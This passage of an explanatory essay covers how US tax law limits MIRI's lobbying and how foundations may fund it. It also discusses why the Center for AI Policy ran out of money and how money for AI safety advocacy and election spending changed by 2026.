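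$225,000 + 5% × $6,500,000 = $550,000

At most a quarter of this limit, or $137,500, can go to grassroots lobbying (Political Law Briefing, 2026). A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, so spending $650,000 on lobbying would cost it another $25,000. If its lobbying spending averages more than 150% of the limit over four years, it loses its tax exemption.

The $550,000 is about a sixth of the $3.2 million that MIRI budgeted for outreach in 2026, but most outreach does not count as lobbying. The IRS, in its *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025), defines direct lobbying as communicating with legislators or other officials about specific legislation and taking a view on it. Grassroots lobbying means communicating with the public about specific legislation, taking a view on it and encouraging people to act, for instance by contacting their representatives.

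An advertisement that warns about superintelligence is not lobbying, but it becomes grassroots lobbying if it also supports a named bill and gives a senator's telephone number. MIRI spent $350,309 on advertising in 2025. If all of that had gone to such lobbying, it would have been more than twice MIRI's grassroots limit under the 501(h) rule.

Two exceptions are especially useful to an organisation like MIRI. A charity can argue for a position in nonpartisan research if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to make up their own minds. It can also give technical advice when a government body or committee asks for it in writing. Much of MIRI's technical governance research could probably fit within these exceptions.

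It is less clear whether a treaty counts as legislation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1.162–29* (2004), a separate rule on business tax deductions, treats a proposed treaty as legislation once the President's representative begins to negotiate it. If the same test applies to charities, MIRI can argue for an international halt without limit until negotiations start, but it would have to be more careful after that, when its campaign was beginning to succeed.

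MIRI said in January 2024 that it worked closely with other organisations that had more freedom to do advocacy. Charities must report their lobbying in Schedule C of their tax return, using Part II-A if they have made the 501(h) election and Part II-B if they have not. Donors can check MIRI's Schedule C to see which rule it follows and how much of its outreach is legally lobbying.

The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* explains that a private foundation can give a charity general support as long as it does not earmark the money for lobbying. The grant remains lawful even if the charity later spends it on lobbying. According to the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a foundation can also support a specific project that includes some lobbying, but its grants cannot exceed the project's non-lobbying budget. If MIRI planned a $1 million project with $200,000 for lobbying, a foundation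 could give up to $800,000.

A foundation such as Good Ventures can therefore lawfully support MIRI's advocacy in the same way it supported MIRI's research, so tax law would not explain a refusal. The law is a much greater obstacle for advocacy groups organised under section 501(c)(4), which can lobby as much as they like. Donors cannot deduct gifts to these groups, and many foundations and donor-advised funds cannot give to them. Williams estimates that this rules out about 38% of American giving.

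MIRI can therefore raise money from more sources than a lobbying group can, but can spend less of it on lobbying. How much that matters depends on how valuable lobbying is compared with other kinds of persuasion. A comment on *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* lists MIRI among the charities that do advocacy and points out that lobbying is only one part of advocacy.

### Why the Center for AI Policy ran out of money

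CAIP was one of those 501(c)(4) groups, and its closure was the main evidence in 2025 that funders were neglecting advocacy. Four volunteers started it in June 2023, and it grew to a staff of ten. It wanted Congress to require independent audits of the most advanced AI systems and to let a government office block the release of any that failed. It also wanted the government to track advanced chips and data centres so that it could impose a pause quickly if it decided to.

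In May 2025 Green-Lowe announced that CAIP had about $150,000 left and needed $133,000 a month. The year before, several donors had each given six-figure sums after a half-hour conversation. Now Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and several others had turned it down. Some said that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, and others said they had better opportunities. Green-Lowe complained in a later comment that donors who thought other groups were more cost-effective would not or could not explain how they had measured this.

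CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional staff, and three offices had accepted changes it proposed to their bills, though none of those bills passed. Williams thought CAIP was making real progress but conceded that nobody really knew what its effect had been.

Green-Lowe used CAIP's difficulties to argue more broadly for moving money from research to advocacy. He estimated that US AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate. He treated the value of the field's work as the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy, so even excellent ideas achieve nothing if nobody promotes them. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, which summarises the argument, he blamed the imbalance partly on the major funders' staff being mostly academic researchers.

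Multiplying research by advocacy explains why a field needs some of each, but it does not show that three to one is the wrong ratio. The right ratio depends on how much another researcher or another advocate would add. Green-Lowe was also trying to save an advocacy organisation, CAIP, although before publishing most of the argument he made it clear that readers could accept it without funding CAIP.

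Williams began with a similar view but later put more of the blame on CAIP. People familiar with the funders said CAIP had hired too quickly and put some staff in unsuitable jobs, and two of its founding members left early. Williams also concluded that most funders did not oppose advocacy, but set a very high standard for it because they worried it could backfire. CAIP's failure is therefore weaker evidence of a general shortage of advocacy funding than it first appeared.

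Muehlhauser wrote that in 2020 his team at Open Philanthropy funded research, training, advice to governments, and some advocacy for goals that seemed likely to help. The team was often unsure whether a policy would do good or harm, and gave tighter regulation as an example. By late 2024 Muehlhauser favoured substantial regulation of the leading AI companies, and said that organisations his team had helped fund regularly proposed policies that nearly all of those companies opposed. But Williams found only one publicly listed grant that Open Philanthropy had recommended for a lobbying group, Americans for Responsible Innovation.

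Muehlhauser also said that policy work aimed at the political right lacked good opportunities more than it lacked money. Some people told Williams much the same about advocacy in general, saying that experienced and trustworthy staff were hard to find. If they were right, extra donations would have achieved less than the small size of the field suggests.

### Is advocacy still short of money?

Williams estimated in 2025 that about $20 million a year went to direct advocacy on AI safety, or 2.5% of all AI safety spending. This was a rough guess, with a range of 1% to 15%. The estimate covered lobbying groups and left out most of what MIRI does.

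A year later, donors were putting large sums into American elections, much of it through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts. Leading the Future, which opposes most AI regulation, had started with more than $100 million from investors and an OpenAI co-founder. By mid-October 2026 it had spent $28.4 million, and it had received no new donations in the previous quarter.

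Hashim and Irwin reported that groups on the other side had become a major source of money. Public First, which Anthropic backs, had just given another $3 million to help the congressional candidate Scott Wiener. Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million in spending, and Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Those three sums alone equal about two fifths of Williams's estimate for a year of direct advocacy. Hashim and Irwin wrote before the elections, so the final totals were probably higher.

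Funders now pay for political work on AI safety, but little of this money is a substitute for a donation to MIRI. As a charity, MIRI cannot take part in election campaigns or receive money meant for them. The candidates who benefit mostly want to regulate AI companies, and Anthropic has no obvious reason to pay for a campaign to stop its own research. Advocacy for a halt may therefore still be short of money, even though advocacy for regulation no longer is. The new money may help MIRI indirectly, by helping to elect people who are willing to listen to it.

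By early 2026, two large gifts had brought MIRI's reserves to about $25 million, enough to operate for more than three years. Another $1 million at that point would mainly have added six weeks. Donors who wanted a halt could have achieved more by giving that money to a smaller organisation such as PauseAI US, which Williams listed as actively looking for funding in 2025.

If MIRI spends the $8 million it planned and raises little else, it will end the year with about $17 million, only slightly more than the two years of reserves it aims for. A past donor can wait for the 2026 accounts without putting the campaign at risk, and meanwhile ask what the first $8 million achieved. But if many donors wait, MIRI will depend even more on whether Moskovitz gives again.
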